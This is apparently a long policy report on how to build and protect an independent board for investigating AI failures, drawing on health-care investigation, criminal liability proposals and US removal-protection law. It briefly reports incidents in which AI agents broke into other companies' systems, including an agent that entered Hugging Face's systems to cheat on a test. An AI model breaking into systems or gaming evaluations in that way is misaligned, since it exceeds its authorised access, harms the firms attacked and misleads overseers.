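### The safe space in English health care

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), established in 2023, gives witnesses more protection than the NTSB does. The NTSB publishes its evidence, and the law limits only what a court may do with its reports. HSSIB must keep secret the material it gathers, including what people tell it, and it does not name individuals or organisations in its reports. People in the health service call this protection the "safe space".

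*Promoting quality improvement*, a legal article about medical records, lists exceptions for disclosures that the investigation requires, that concern safety risks, or that the High Court orders. HSSIB can also disclose material to help prosecute someone for obstructing an investigation.

Rosie Benneyworth, HSSIB's interim chief executive, defended the rule before members of Parliament in June 2026. The Public Bill Committee's *Examination of Witness* (2026) records her saying that staff could talk without fear of being sanctioned, told off by their manager or losing their job. Patients, too, sometimes worry that they will get worse care if they complain. She had "no doubt" that the safe space improves safety.

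The best-known objection to protecting interviews is that it keeps the truth from the people with the strongest claim to it. Quick (2022), in *Duties of Candour in Healthcare*, accepted that there may be good reasons to keep a nurse's statement out of a disciplinary hearing, but thought it wrong to hide that statement from a harmed patient or a bereaved family. Patients and families want to know why the harm happened as well as what happened, and the cause often involves staffing, equipment or poor communication, which protected interviews tend to cover. If an AI agent disabled a hospital's computers, the hospital would similarly want to know whether the developer had ignored a warning.

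Evaluations have not shown whether the protection works. For *How can specialist investigation agencies inform system-wide learning for patient safety* (2025), Crompton, Waring and colleagues interviewed 33 people inside and outside HSSIB's predecessor between 2019 and 2021, and analysed its reports. They found that the organisation had struggled to establish its independence, choose its cases, settle on a method and develop its investigators' skills. But the interviews took place before Parliament put the safe space into law, so they can't show whether legal protection made witnesses more candid. The researchers also designed the study with the organisation's executives, and Benneyworth co-wrote the paper.

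Ministers considered extending the safe space to hospitals' own investigations but dropped the idea in 2017. Some staff feared that employers would use it to force them to incriminate themselves, according to Brachers' *Safe Space Proposal Abandoned* (2017). Protecting what employees tell an AI developer's internal review would create a further danger, because the company could make awkward facts secret by having its own lawyers ask about them first. The protection should therefore cover only interviews with the public investigator.

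### The case for prosecution

Some safety failures are better described as choices than as accidents. Suppose a manager knows that a test environment has a route to the internet but runs the test anyway because closing the route would delay a release. A safety board could describe the decision and recommend a different one next time, but it could not find the company at fault, and the company could ignore the recommendation.

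*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) argues that better reporting rules would tell the public more, but that only the criminal law can mark conduct as wrongful. Civil damages move money between two parties, and a victim may not want to sue. Hugging Face, for example, formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, which made commercial sense for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. A criminal court could condemn a developer publicly, order it to withdraw a model, or put it on probation and supervise its reforms.

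The main legal obstacle is intent. Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, and a company has no mind. American courts hold a company responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their work and for its benefit. English courts apply a narrower test, which requires a senior manager acting within their authority. Both approaches require a human who committed the crime. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, prosecutors could have started with that employee. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so prosecutors have no offender whose crime they can attribute to the company.

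The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would solve this by treating the AI like an employee. If a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the system's conduct would count as the company's own. Slabe calls the idea elegant but prefers a new offence. Under Diamantis's rule, the quality of a company's safeguards would not affect its guilt. Courts would also have to infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, which may be hard to prove. Prosecutors would still have to fit the AI's behaviour to a crime written for people.

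Slabe bases his model on a 2023 British offence, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. In the AI version, the prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set in law, and that the defendant had developed and deployed it, even if only internally. It would not have to prove what the AI or any manager intended. The company could then avoid conviction only by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

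This would cover OpenAI's internal research model, which may fall outside the EU's AI Act. OpenAI would also have to justify in public its safeguards and its decision to switch off some protections for the test. But a prosecution would be possible only if the harm met the threshold, so a court could not hear a case about a near miss, however reckless the company had been. A safety board could investigate a near miss before anybody got hurt.

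The most contentious part of Slabe's proposal is putting the burden of proof on the defendant. He points to American cases from 1943 and 1975 in which the Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior officers for what their employees had done, while allowing a defence for officers who had been powerless to prevent it. He also cites TD Bank, which pleaded guilty in 2024 to failing to maintain adequate controls on money laundering. But that offence requires a wilful failure, so prosecutors have to prove more than they would under his proposal.

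It is also unclear what precautions would count as reasonable for a frontier developer. A developer might defend itself by pointing to the standards that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write. Slabe expects few convictions and says the purpose is to change how companies behave, though he cites no evidence that the British offences have done so. The new offence would encourage developers to document their precautions but discourage employees from putting their doubts in writing.

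### Private verifiers, insurers and existing law

Other writers doubt that government can keep up with AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several certifiers would compete on cost, methods and technical standards, and Ball thinks they would adapt faster than a central regulator.

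He would also have them oversee whole companies instead of individual models, since developers now update models almost weekly. That would let them oversee internal models and research practices too.

Gillian Hadfield's version, called "regulatory markets", gives developers less choice, because they would have to buy oversight from private regulators that the government would license and hold accountable for safety results. Legislators have begun to adopt ideas of this kind. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a Connecticut pilot that allows up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. A California bill that offered a shield from liability failed this session.

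The article's objection is that developers would usually choose and pay the verifiers themselves, so a strict verifier could lose business to a lenient one. METR took no fee from OpenAI and still felt some pressure to stay on good terms with it. A verifier that depended on developers' fees would feel more. If a verifier had certified a company's safeguards and then investigated an accident in which they failed, it would also partly be investigating itself. Congress tried to end this conflict in aviation.

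AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would lose money, so it would have good reason to inspect safeguards and charge reckless companies more. Insurance would work better still if the law made developers pay for harm regardless of how careful they had been, a rule the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes. But an insurer investigates a loss to decide whether to pay and what to charge next time. It has no particular reason to tell the public or its client's competitors what went wrong, and it pays only up to the policy limit, even if the damage is greater.

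Courts and existing agencies can get some of the facts without any new law. On 24 August, Alabama used its consumer-protection laws to subpoena OpenAI, after 15 states had demanded records and tighter controls. Lawsuits can also establish what happened without an official report. In the litigation over BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the judge excluded all the investigators' material from the trial, and the parties had to prove their case without it. That worked because many people had lost a lot of money and wanted to sue. Nobody has comparable reasons to spend years in court over an attack that did limited damage, even if the next one could be much worse.

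### Whether people talk more when nobody can punish them

Much of the case for a safety board depends on the claim that people speak more candidly when no punishment follows. Good evidence shows that fear keeps people quiet. In staff surveys of England's National Health Service (NHS), nearly two-fifths of respondents said for four years running that they did not feel safe to speak up about concerns, according to Patient Safety Learning, a British charity. The share did not change significantly in the latest of these surveys, in 2024, the year after HSSIB opened. That is little evidence of whether the safe space works, because HSSIB runs only a few national investigations and most staff will never meet one of its investigators.

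It is harder to show that protection solves the problem. Aviation is the usual example, and Benneyworth credits a century of work by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over that century. The American compromise of 1934 doesn't isolate the effect of protection either, because Congress introduced protection along with subpoenas and compulsory publication. Quick accepts that collecting more safety information helps airlines learn. But most of the incidents aviation staff report, Quick notes, are near misses, and those are easier to admit to than a mistake that killed someone.

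The medical evidence is mixed. Research has found that fear of litigation is one reason doctors don't tell patients about errors. Doctors also find it painful to admit harm, lack training in how to do it, and underestimate how much patients want to know. A promise not to punish would address only the fear of litigation. Reviews of hospital reporting systems have also found little evidence that they made patients safer, so more candour does not guarantee better care.

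Some American hospitals tell patients about errors and offer compensation early, while patients keep the right to sue. Studies of these programmes found that openness did not raise the hospitals' liability costs and may have lowered them. Hospitals can therefore be honest about errors without immunity from lawsuits, although those that adopt these programmes may have been unusually open to begin with.

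Compulsion has had mixed results too. Since 2014, English health organisations have had a legal duty to tell patients about serious harm. Quick describes a review of severe birth injuries that hospitals had reported to the body that handles NHS negligence claims. Only 77% of the hospital trusts had told the families, and only 30% of the families had been asked to take part in an investigation. But the penalties were small. In 2019, one trust paid £1,250 for failing to apologise to a bereaved family within a reasonable time. The figures show that a weakly enforced duty leaves large gaps, but we can't tell from them what effect a heavy penalty would have.

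None of these studies compares what similar witnesses said with and without legal protection. Protection probably helps some frightened people to talk, but nobody knows how many or how much more they say.

### Testimony at an AI company

Investigators of AI failures depend less on witnesses than accident investigators did in 1930, because much of the evidence is in logs. METR's account in August improved mainly because OpenAI handed over more transcripts. A promise of confidentiality can encourage witnesses to talk, but to get logs, investigators need a legal right to demand them.

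Logs contain much less information about the people in charge. They might show that a safeguard was off, but not who approved that, what he had been told or why nobody acted on the warning signs in late May. To find that out, investigators need emails, meeting notes and interviews. Testimony is therefore most useful on the company's own conduct, but witnesses also have the most to lose by talking about it. Employees may be risking their jobs, and a company that faces prosecution will probably give them lawyers who advise them to say little.

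Witnesses would also be difficult to keep anonymous because there are so few frontier developers. HSSIB can leave out a hospital's name because England has many hospitals, but readers would recognise the company whose agents attacked Hugging Face. METR interviewed only nine OpenAI researchers, so colleagues might guess who said what. A law against dismissing or suing witnesses would protect them better than leaving out their names.

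Developers also keep secrets from one another for commercial reasons, and a promise not to punish them would not change that. But a board that oversees a few companies can subpoena each of them, and does not have to win the trust of thousands of volunteers, as a confidential reporting system does.

The argument that people speak more candidly when they are safe from punishment is strongest for individuals. An engineer may well stay silent to protect her career, but it doesn't follow that her employer should be safe from fines. Punishing the company might still discourage employees who own its shares or feel loyal to it from speaking up, so the two cases can't be separated completely. But a law can protect people who tell the truth and still hold the company responsible.

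### Combining the two

The simplest combination would put both functions in one organisation and keep the teams apart. The British government recently wanted to do this by moving HSSIB into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health providers in England and can prosecute them. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026), a fact sheet from May, argued that recommendations would carry more weight if they came from the regulator, and that the two sides would learn from each other. Only investigation staff would see protected material, with some exceptions in the law. In the debate recorded in the Public Bill Committee's *Clause 59* (2026), the health minister Karin Smyth said that HSSIB's isolation had made it less effective.

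Benneyworth had already told the same committee in June that investigators inside the CQC would find it very difficult to criticise the CQC. She also thought witnesses might lose confidence if investigators and regulators even shared an email address. The CQC itself warned that one part of the organisation might go to the High Court to obtain evidence that another part was trying to keep secret. It had not yet found a way to resolve the conflict completely, according to Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'*.

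The government dropped the plan in October 2026, as Patient Safety Learning reported that week. The merger never happened, so nobody knows whether the internal wall would have worked. But when the investigators and the regulator both doubt that witnesses will trust an arrangement, that doubt alone may stop witnesses from coming forward. Two separate bodies look safer for AI as well, although they would compete for the same small group of experts.

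Separate bodies need a rule about what they share. Under one-way referral, a safety board can pass evidence of a possible crime to a prosecutor, but the prosecutor cannot demand the board's interviews. HSSIB works roughly like this. Benneyworth told the Public Bill Committee that HSSIB has procedures for escalating criminal matters and that other regulators can investigate at the same time. A regulator that wants protected material has to ask the High Court. The grounds for referral should be narrow and public, such as destroying records or lying to investigators, because a board that could refer any serious mistake could promise little protection to the people it interviews.

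The prosecutor also should not have to wait for the board to finish. The NTSB took an average of 20 months to complete each of the 99 major reports that its members approved between 2016 and 2020, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Rosa describes aviation lawsuits that stall while the parties wait for investigators to release data or wreckage. Such delays should be easier to avoid with AI, because investigators can copy a log and give it to a prosecutor the same day, whereas only one laboratory at a time can examine a broken engine.

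The most promising compromise would protect testimony but not documents. A court could not use an engineer's interview against her, but prosecutors and victims would still have access to logs, emails and safety plans. A company could not make a damaging email secret by handing it to the board. The board could also show victims what witnesses had said, which would meet much of Quick's objection to the safe space. Legislators would have to decide whether prosecutors may follow up leads from a protected interview, and whether the interview can be used against the employer. If it can't, prosecutions for Slabe's offence would be weakened less than most, because the offence depends on the harm done and the precautions taken, and documents can prove much of both.

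The company itself could have a duty to be frank. A British bill on public accountability, known as the Hillsborough Law after the 1989 football stadium disaster, would require public authorities and officials to be candid with inquiries or face criminal penalties. By October 2026 it had reached the House of Lords. Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill* explains that the duty would extend to some private companies, including direct contractors of public authorities and companies with health and safety responsibilities connected to the incident. A developer with no such link would probably fall outside the bill, so a law on AI investigations would need to impose the duty directly. That law could make it a crime for a developer to mislead the board, while still protecting employees who tell the board the truth.

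## Appointing the members and protecting their independence

An honest report on an AI failure may embarrass the developer, the president who appointed the investigators, or a regulator that missed the warning signs. A board therefore needs independence from all three, and a design that protects it from one may leave it exposed to another.

Independence from developers means a company under investigation cannot reward or punish the investigators. METR was not fully independent in August, because its future work depends on invitations. Independence from the government of the day means a president or minister cannot end a case by dismissing the people who run it. A president might want to protect a company whose models the armed forces use, or damage one whose executives have criticised him. Independence from a regulator matters when that regulator reviewed the model or its safeguards before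 they failed. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation for a similar reason.

In the United States, independence from the president became much harder to guarantee on 29 June 2026.

### What the Supreme Court decided in Trump v. Slaughter

Congress has traditionally given members of independent boards removal protection, which means the president can dismiss them only for a stated cause such as neglect of duty. FTC members had this protection, but in March 2025 President Trump fired the agency's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's removal protection on the theory that the agency exercised no executive power.

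In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six of the nine justices that protecting Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioners from dismissal at will was unconstitutional. He reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so officials who use that power must answer to him, and he must be able to dismiss them at will. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases against them, and sues for penalties in federal court. The majority treated this work as executive and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

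Roberts also argued that insulating an agency from the president gives Congress more influence over it, so the agency is still subject to politics and voters find it harder to know whom to blame. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, feared that presidents would use agencies to hurt their enemies and help their allies. Chemerinsky (2026), in *A President Unbound*, sides with her and thinks the ruling also effectively overturned *Morrison v. Olson*, the 1988 decision that upheld the independent counsel. Both concerns apply to an AI board, because an unelected board could badly hurt a company, and a president who controlled the board could order it to do so.

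The Court did not define the limits of executive power, and it left open the question of special courts such as the Tax Court. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out that the Court also did not say whether a president can directly dismiss "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. An AI board's chief investigator would probably be an inferior officer.

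On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted 5–4 to keep Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in office while her case continued. The law firm Paul Weiss explains that the majority upheld the Federal Reserve's protection because it follows the tradition of the early national banks, which presidents did not control. An AI board has no comparable historical predecessor to support such protection.

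### Whether a board that only investigates is different

The best argument for protecting an AI board comes from the *Slaughter* opinion itself. Roberts noted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and he cited pages 137 to 138 of *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 decision about the Federal Election Commission. Congressional leaders had chosen four of that commission's six voting members. The Court held that a commission appointed this way could not enforce election law but could investigate and gather information, because Congress could have given that work to one of its own committees. Five justices joined the part of *Slaughter* that cites this passage, and all six in the majority agreed in another part that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions. A board that establishes why a model failed and recommends new laws to Congress would arguably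 be helping with those functions.

In December 2025, before *Slaughter*, a federal appeals court considered a similar line in *Harris v. Bessent* (posted by Democracy Docket, 2025). The court suggested that Congress might still be able to protect agencies with purely advisory functions, such as the US Commission on Civil Rights. That commission can subpoena witnesses and documents, so the judges apparently did not think that subpoena power alone makes an agency executive. But they raised protection for advisory agencies only as a possibility.

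Other passages in *Slaughter* point the other way. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it executes a congressional mandate against private parties, and he described investigative powers, like prosecutorial ones, as "quintessentially executive". A subpoena for OpenAI's transcripts would be directed at a private party. Also, *Buckley* was about who may appoint officials, and it does not settle who may dismiss them.

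The argument becomes harder still if a company refuses to comply, because someone must then ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. The *Slaughter* majority put the discretionary power to seek relief in court at the core of executive authority. A board that can sue therefore looks more like the FTC, whereas one that has to ask the attorney general to sue, as the Commission on Civil Rights does, stays closer to *Buckley*. But the president can then protect a favoured company by telling the attorney general not to sue.

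Alvin Brown's case is the closest test so far. Trump removed Brown, a Democrat, from the NTSB in May 2025 by an email that gave no reason. On 31 October 2026, Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed both of Brown's suits, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. She held that NTSB members exercise executive power, so Congress cannot protect them from removal. *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, reports that Friedrich accepted that the president had broken the statute but held that the statute could not override the Constitution. The executive functions she listed were investigating accidents, coordinating disaster responses, assisting law enforcement and issuing binding regulations. In mid-November the Clearinghouse's record showed no appeal. An appeal could not put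 Brown back for long, because his term ends on 31 December.

A new board could try to argue that it differs from the NTSB because it only investigates. The NTSB also makes airlines report accidents and preserve wreckage, and it hears appeals from pilots who have lost their licences. But Friedrich's list included investigating accidents too. No court has yet decided whether Congress can protect the members of a board that only investigates but can subpoena private companies. Legislators should therefore write the protection into the law and plan for the possibility that the courts will strike it down.

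Legislators can slightly improve the odds that members' protection from removal will survive in court by how they draft the statute. They could put the duties to report incidents and keep logs in the statute itself, so that the board never has to write binding rules. They also have to make the protection explicit. A trial judge ruled that the law governing the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which monitors government surveillance, implied protection for its members. An appeals court suspended his order in July 2025 because the statute did not clearly limit the president's power to remove them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

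The law should also state that if a court strikes down the members' protection from removal, the rest of the law stays in force. Paul Weiss expects companies to challenge agencies' past actions by arguing that the agencies were unlawfully structured, and a developer would have good reason to use this argument against a subpoena. The Court has usually struck out an invalid removal clause and left the rest of the law standing, but in *Slaughter* it did not rule on whether to do so.

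### How boards lose their members

Dismissals have already changed several boards. Trump removed the FTC's Democrats, leaving only Republicans. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) points out that nothing now stops a president from leaving such seats empty. Senator Markey's bill would allow no more than three of five members to come from one party, but such a rule does not require anyone to fill the other two seats.

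The three Democrats on the Consumer Product Safety Commission were fired in May 2025, the same month they voted to keep officials from the administration's cost-cutting team, who had come to fire staff, out of the building. A trial judge reinstated them, but an appeals court reversed his decision in September 2026. He closed the case on 30 November, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026). Members of an AI board who tried to protect their engineers from political dismissal could lose their own jobs in the same way.

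Members of the president's own party can be removed too. In March 2026 the White House fired Todd Inman, a Republican member of the NTSB, and accused him of missing at least half of the board's meetings, among other things. Inman denied the accusations and called his removal a "political hit job", Fortune (2026) reported. The three remaining members could see that he had lost his job before any neutral body examined the charges.

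The Senate can refuse to confirm a replacement, but it may not want to. It had confirmed Brown by voice vote, according to Democracy Forward's *Brown v Trump amended complaint* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump’s Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026) reports that the Senate approved his successor, John DeLeeuw, by 50 votes to 45 on party lines in February 2026, while Brown was still suing. DeLeeuw was a pilot and an executive at American Airlines. His experience is useful to a board that investigates airlines, but his appointment also gave a dismissed member's seat to a recent airline executive.

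A president can also disable a board without abolishing it. The privacy board had one active member left after Trump dismissed its three Democrats in January 2025, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. Two of the three argued in court that he dismissed them to leave the board with too few members to act, and so keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated privacy.

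### The Cyber Safety Review Board and the Chemical Safety Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board had no statute to protect it. It started work in February 2022 with 15 members, including executives from Google and security companies, and published three reviews in just under three years. In the last, in April 2024, it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into the email accounts of senior American officials, and called the company's security culture inadequate. So a board with industry members and no subpoena power could produce a harsh report, although it needed Microsoft's cooperation.

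The board was less independent of its own department. President Biden's order told it to begin with the SolarWinds intrusion, in which Russian hackers broke into several federal agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security. The board, which a Homeland Security official chaired, instead reviewed a flaw in widely used software. Officials said others had already studied SolarWinds closely. That may be a sufficient explanation, but outsiders could not rule out that the department wanted to avoid an inquiry into itself.

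When the department dismissed the members in January 2025, it did not have to give a reason or ask Congress. The board never published the review they were working on. A statute would not necessarily have protected the members from dismissal.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates explosions and leaks at industrial plants, had much stronger legal foundations and still came close to failing. *Division of Power and Responsibilities*, a Justice Department opinion, describes it as a "tenure-protected" agency, created by a 1990 law, with five members whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The board did not begin work until 1998, because successive administrations had not provided the members or the money.

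During Trump's first term, the White House proposed abolishing the board in every annual budget. Congress kept funding it, but the seats emptied as terms ended and members left. From May 2020 until early 2022, the board had one member out of five. In 2022 it had a backlog of 17 investigations, which it did not finish until the end of 2023. In 2025 the White House again asked Congress to close the board, which cost about $14 million a year.

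Removal protection would not have prevented the backlog, because the president did not have to fire anyone, only leave seats empty. A law can reduce this risk by letting members stay on after their terms end, as the privacy board's members can for up to a year if no successor takes office. The law can also stagger terms so that seats do not all fall vacant at once, and let permanent staff gather evidence while the board is short of members. An AI board would need these provisions more than the Chemical Safety Board did, because a developer can delete a model or its logs in minutes, while wreckage from an explosion may still be there a year later.

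### Where to put the board

The table compares five possible homes for an investigating body.

| Seat | Who can dismiss its leaders | Who can cut or withhold its money | Independence from regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-standing federal board | The president, probably at will | Congress; the White House budget office can delay spending | Strong, if the board does no regulating |
| Unit inside a federal agency | The president, and usually the department's head | The parent agency, as well as Congress | Weak when the parent's own conduct is in question |
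| Body serving Congress | Congress | Congress | Strong |
| State body | The governor or legislature, depending on state law | The state legislature | Depends on where the state puts it |
| European Commission's AI Office | The Commission, which employs its staff | The Commission, the European Parliament and member states | None, because it is the regulator |

A unit inside an agency, such as the ROOT CAUSE board in CISA, is as vulnerable to interference by the president as a free-standing board, and it also depends on the agency for budget, staff and lawyers. If CISA had to save money, its managers could move the investigators to other work without any public decision to close the board.

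A body serving Congress would avoid the problem in *Slaughter*, because its staff would not work for the president. The obvious model is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Its head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. But Congress cannot give such a body executive work, so it could not make a developer repair anything, and its investigators might come under pressure from whichever party controlled Congress. Congress could also close the body by ending its funding, as a new majority did in 1995 to the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science for more than two decades.

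*Slaughter* concerns the federal executive, so it does not prevent a state from protecting its own officials. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, could create a board whose members the president could not remove. The board would still have trouble obtaining records from developers elsewhere or classified evidence. Congress could also override the state's law, and a governor might hesitate to antagonise some of the state's largest taxpayers.

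EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, which gives them more formal independence than an American board now has. The European Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign by a two-thirds vote but cannot dismiss the head of the AI Office. However, that official has no special protection from the commissioners. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, so its leaders may have reasons unrelated to the case to go slowly on an American company.

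For the United States, a free-standing board still looks best, because a board inside CISA would answer to the agency as well as to the president. But relying on the federal board alone would be risky. A state investigator with its own right to demand records would give the public another source of facts if a president left the federal board without members.

Congress could also discourage dismissals by requiring the president to give legislators written reasons before a removal takes effect, as the law already does for inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. That rule did not stop Trump from firing about 17 inspectors general without the required notice in January 2025, and a judge who later found the firings unlawful did not reinstate them. The Congressional Research Service suggests other options, including rules on how many members must be present or agree before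 a board can act. Such rules would limit what a president's allies could do with the board, but they could also stop it from acting at all.

### Paying for investigations

A board that has to ask for its whole budget every year can lose its funding in the middle of a case. Congress could instead appropriate money for several years at a time and set up a reserve for unusually large investigations, so that the board does not have to ask politicians for more money when it is about to criticise someone.

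Congress could also raise the money through a levy on frontier developers. Unlike a company that hires its own verifier, a developer would have to pay whether or not it liked the findings. Congress should write the formula into the statute rather than leave it to periodic negotiation. Drug companies help pay for the Food and Drug Administration's reviews through fees that they renegotiate with the agency every five years, and each negotiation gives them a chance to ask for something in return.

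No funding arrangement completely protects an agency from Congress. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations by Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. The next year, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

An AI board's budget has to cover computing as well as salaries. In August, METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models for a single review by three people. That use was worth almost 3% of the Chemical Safety Board's annual budget. A board that could not afford that much computing would have to accept help from a developer or read less of the evidence.

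### Experts with ties to developers

Many of the experts an AI board needs own shares in a developer, used to work for one, or hope to. A rule excluding them all would leave the board without the skills it needs.

Shares are the easiest tie to regulate. Federal criminal law already bars officials from working on matters that affect their own or their spouse's financial interests. For an AI board, the ban should cover shares in every frontier developer, because someone who owns part of Anthropic could gain from a damaging report on OpenAI. It should also cover shares in the large suppliers and investors, such as NVIDIA and Microsoft. Shares in private companies can be difficult to sell, and any sale can produce a large tax bill. Executive-branch officials who have to sell can often postpone the tax, and Congress could extend that rule to board members if it placed the board outside the executive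 branch.

Conflicts of interest from past and future jobs are harder to deal with. Federal ethics rules generally keep new officials out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency makes an exception. A longer cooling-off period would put more distance between investigators and their former colleagues, but AI changes so quickly that a researcher who had spent three years away might no longer understand current systems. The period after leaving the board matters more, because an investigator who hopes for a job at OpenAI has a reason to be gentle with the company, while one who used to work there may be either loyal or resentful. A ban of perhaps two years on working for any company the person had investigated would remove much of the temptation. It would also put off some applicants, so the board might have to keep paying former members for part of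 that time.

Recusal, or standing aside from a particular case, works better on a large board than on a small one. When the Cyber Safety Review Board examined Microsoft, an acting deputy chair replaced Heather Adkins of Google, which competes with Microsoft, and the board still had plenty of members. On a board of five, two recusals would leave three people to decide. Because there are so few frontier developers, a member who came from one might also have to stand aside when the board investigated its rivals, and so miss most of the important cases.

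It would be easier to choose voting members who never worked for a developer and put the AI specialists on the staff. The NTSB's statute (published on GovInfo) requires at least three of the five members to have technical standing, which can be in safety engineering or human factors (the study of how people use equipment and make mistakes) as well as transport. Someone who has spent twenty years investigating plane crashes or hospital errors knows how to question an organisation about a bad decision, and the staff could explain the logs to her. But she would depend on them for the technical findings, so at least one or two members should be able to tell when the staff's explanation is wrong.

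Staff with that knowledge are expensive. Most federal civil servants cannot earn much more than $200,000 a year, and leading developers pay experienced researchers several times that. Congress lets some financial regulators pay above the normal scale and could let an investigative body do the same, though its salaries would still be lower than the companies'. Universities could lend researchers for a year or two. Developers could lend them too, but employees who expect to return to a developer should not work on investigations of that developer or its competitors.

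Some ties would also not appear in a financial disclosure. A researcher at a nonprofit may rely on a developer for access to models, or on donors who own the developer's shares. Another may have spent years publicly calling for the company to close. The board could publish these ties for everyone working on a case, and let someone outside the investigation decide who must step aside. It could still hire groups like METR to answer specific technical questions, for a fee that does not depend on the answer, while its own staff decide what the evidence means.

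## Deciding which events to investigate

Even a well-funded board with secure members needs an opening rule that sets out which events start an investigation and who makes the decision. Legislators can choose from several kinds of rule.

### Ways to open a case

The strictest rules give investigators no choice about which events to investigate. Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aircraft accident in the United States, more than a thousand a year. Federal regulations count an event as an accident if someone is killed or seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged, between the time people board for a flight and the time they get off. The board therefore can't spare a well-connected airline or single out an unpopular one. It can handle the workload because the statute lets it decide how much detail each case needs, and most crashes of small planes get only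 a brief report.

A duty like this depends on events that people can recognise without much argument. Airlines and pilots rarely dispute that a plane crashed, even if they disagree about why. European aviation law extends the duty to serious near misses and lists examples to make them easier to recognise, such as two aircraft avoiding a collision only by a sudden manoeuvre. An AI law could also list examples, such as an agent entering a computer outside its developer's network without permission, or an outsider copying a model's weights.

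Under a harm threshold, investigators open a case only after a certain number of deaths or amount of damage, which keeps the caseload small. Outsiders can check whether an event met the threshold, and companies don't have to worry about a federal inquiry over a minor bug. But the amount of harm depends partly on luck. The near miss at Cohere, for example, was harmless only because the test environment had no internet connection.

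Congress could instead let the investigators choose, as it does for road accidents, which are too numerous for the NTSB to investigate them all. Legislators can't foresee every way a model might fail, and discretion would let investigators examine failures the law didn't anticipate. But a biased investigator could misuse that discretion, and Americans remember the independent counsels, whose cases could start from allegations backed by little evidence.

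Requiring a vote to open an investigation, as the ROOT CAUSE Act would, makes it harder for one zealous official to start a case, but it also lets the people who vote block one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, has tried both requiring a vote and not requiring one. Its staff can ask for documents informally, but they need a formal order of investigation to issue subpoenas. In 2009, after failing to catch Bernard Madoff's fraud, the commission let its director of enforcement issue these orders so that staff could move faster. In March 2025 the commissioners took the power back, saying they wanted investigations to follow the commission's priorities more closely.

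Companies gained some protection from overeager staff. But the president appoints the commissioners and, since *Slaughter*, can probably dismiss them at will, so a White House that wanted to protect a company could press a few of its own appointees to vote no. An AI board could instead let the chief investigator start a short inquiry alone and have the members vote only on whether to turn it into a full investigation. If they voted no, they would have to publish their reasons.

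Outside experts can alert investigators to something they have missed. The EU's scientific panel, for example, can issue qualified alerts. The FRONTIER Act would require the private verifiers that the largest developers hire to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the government, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Auditors may soon be another source of referrals in California. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September that set standards for independent AI audits. An auditor may be the first outsider to see that a safeguard has failed, but may hesitate to report a client who can hire someone else.

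Victims and employees often know about a failure before any official does. GovAI notes that the public learned of this year's incidents from independent researchers, government testers, AI companies and the firms that AI agents had broken into. Under both the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), anyone can report an incident, but officials must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's.

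A right to petition for an investigation would oblige officials to answer. US federal employees already have a similar right. When a whistleblower makes a disclosure, the Office of Special Counsel has 45 days to decide whether it probably shows wrongdoing. If the office decides it does, the agency concerned must investigate. Competitors and campaigners might send an AI board many weak petitions, so petitioners should have to supply some evidence, such as a server log or an internal email.

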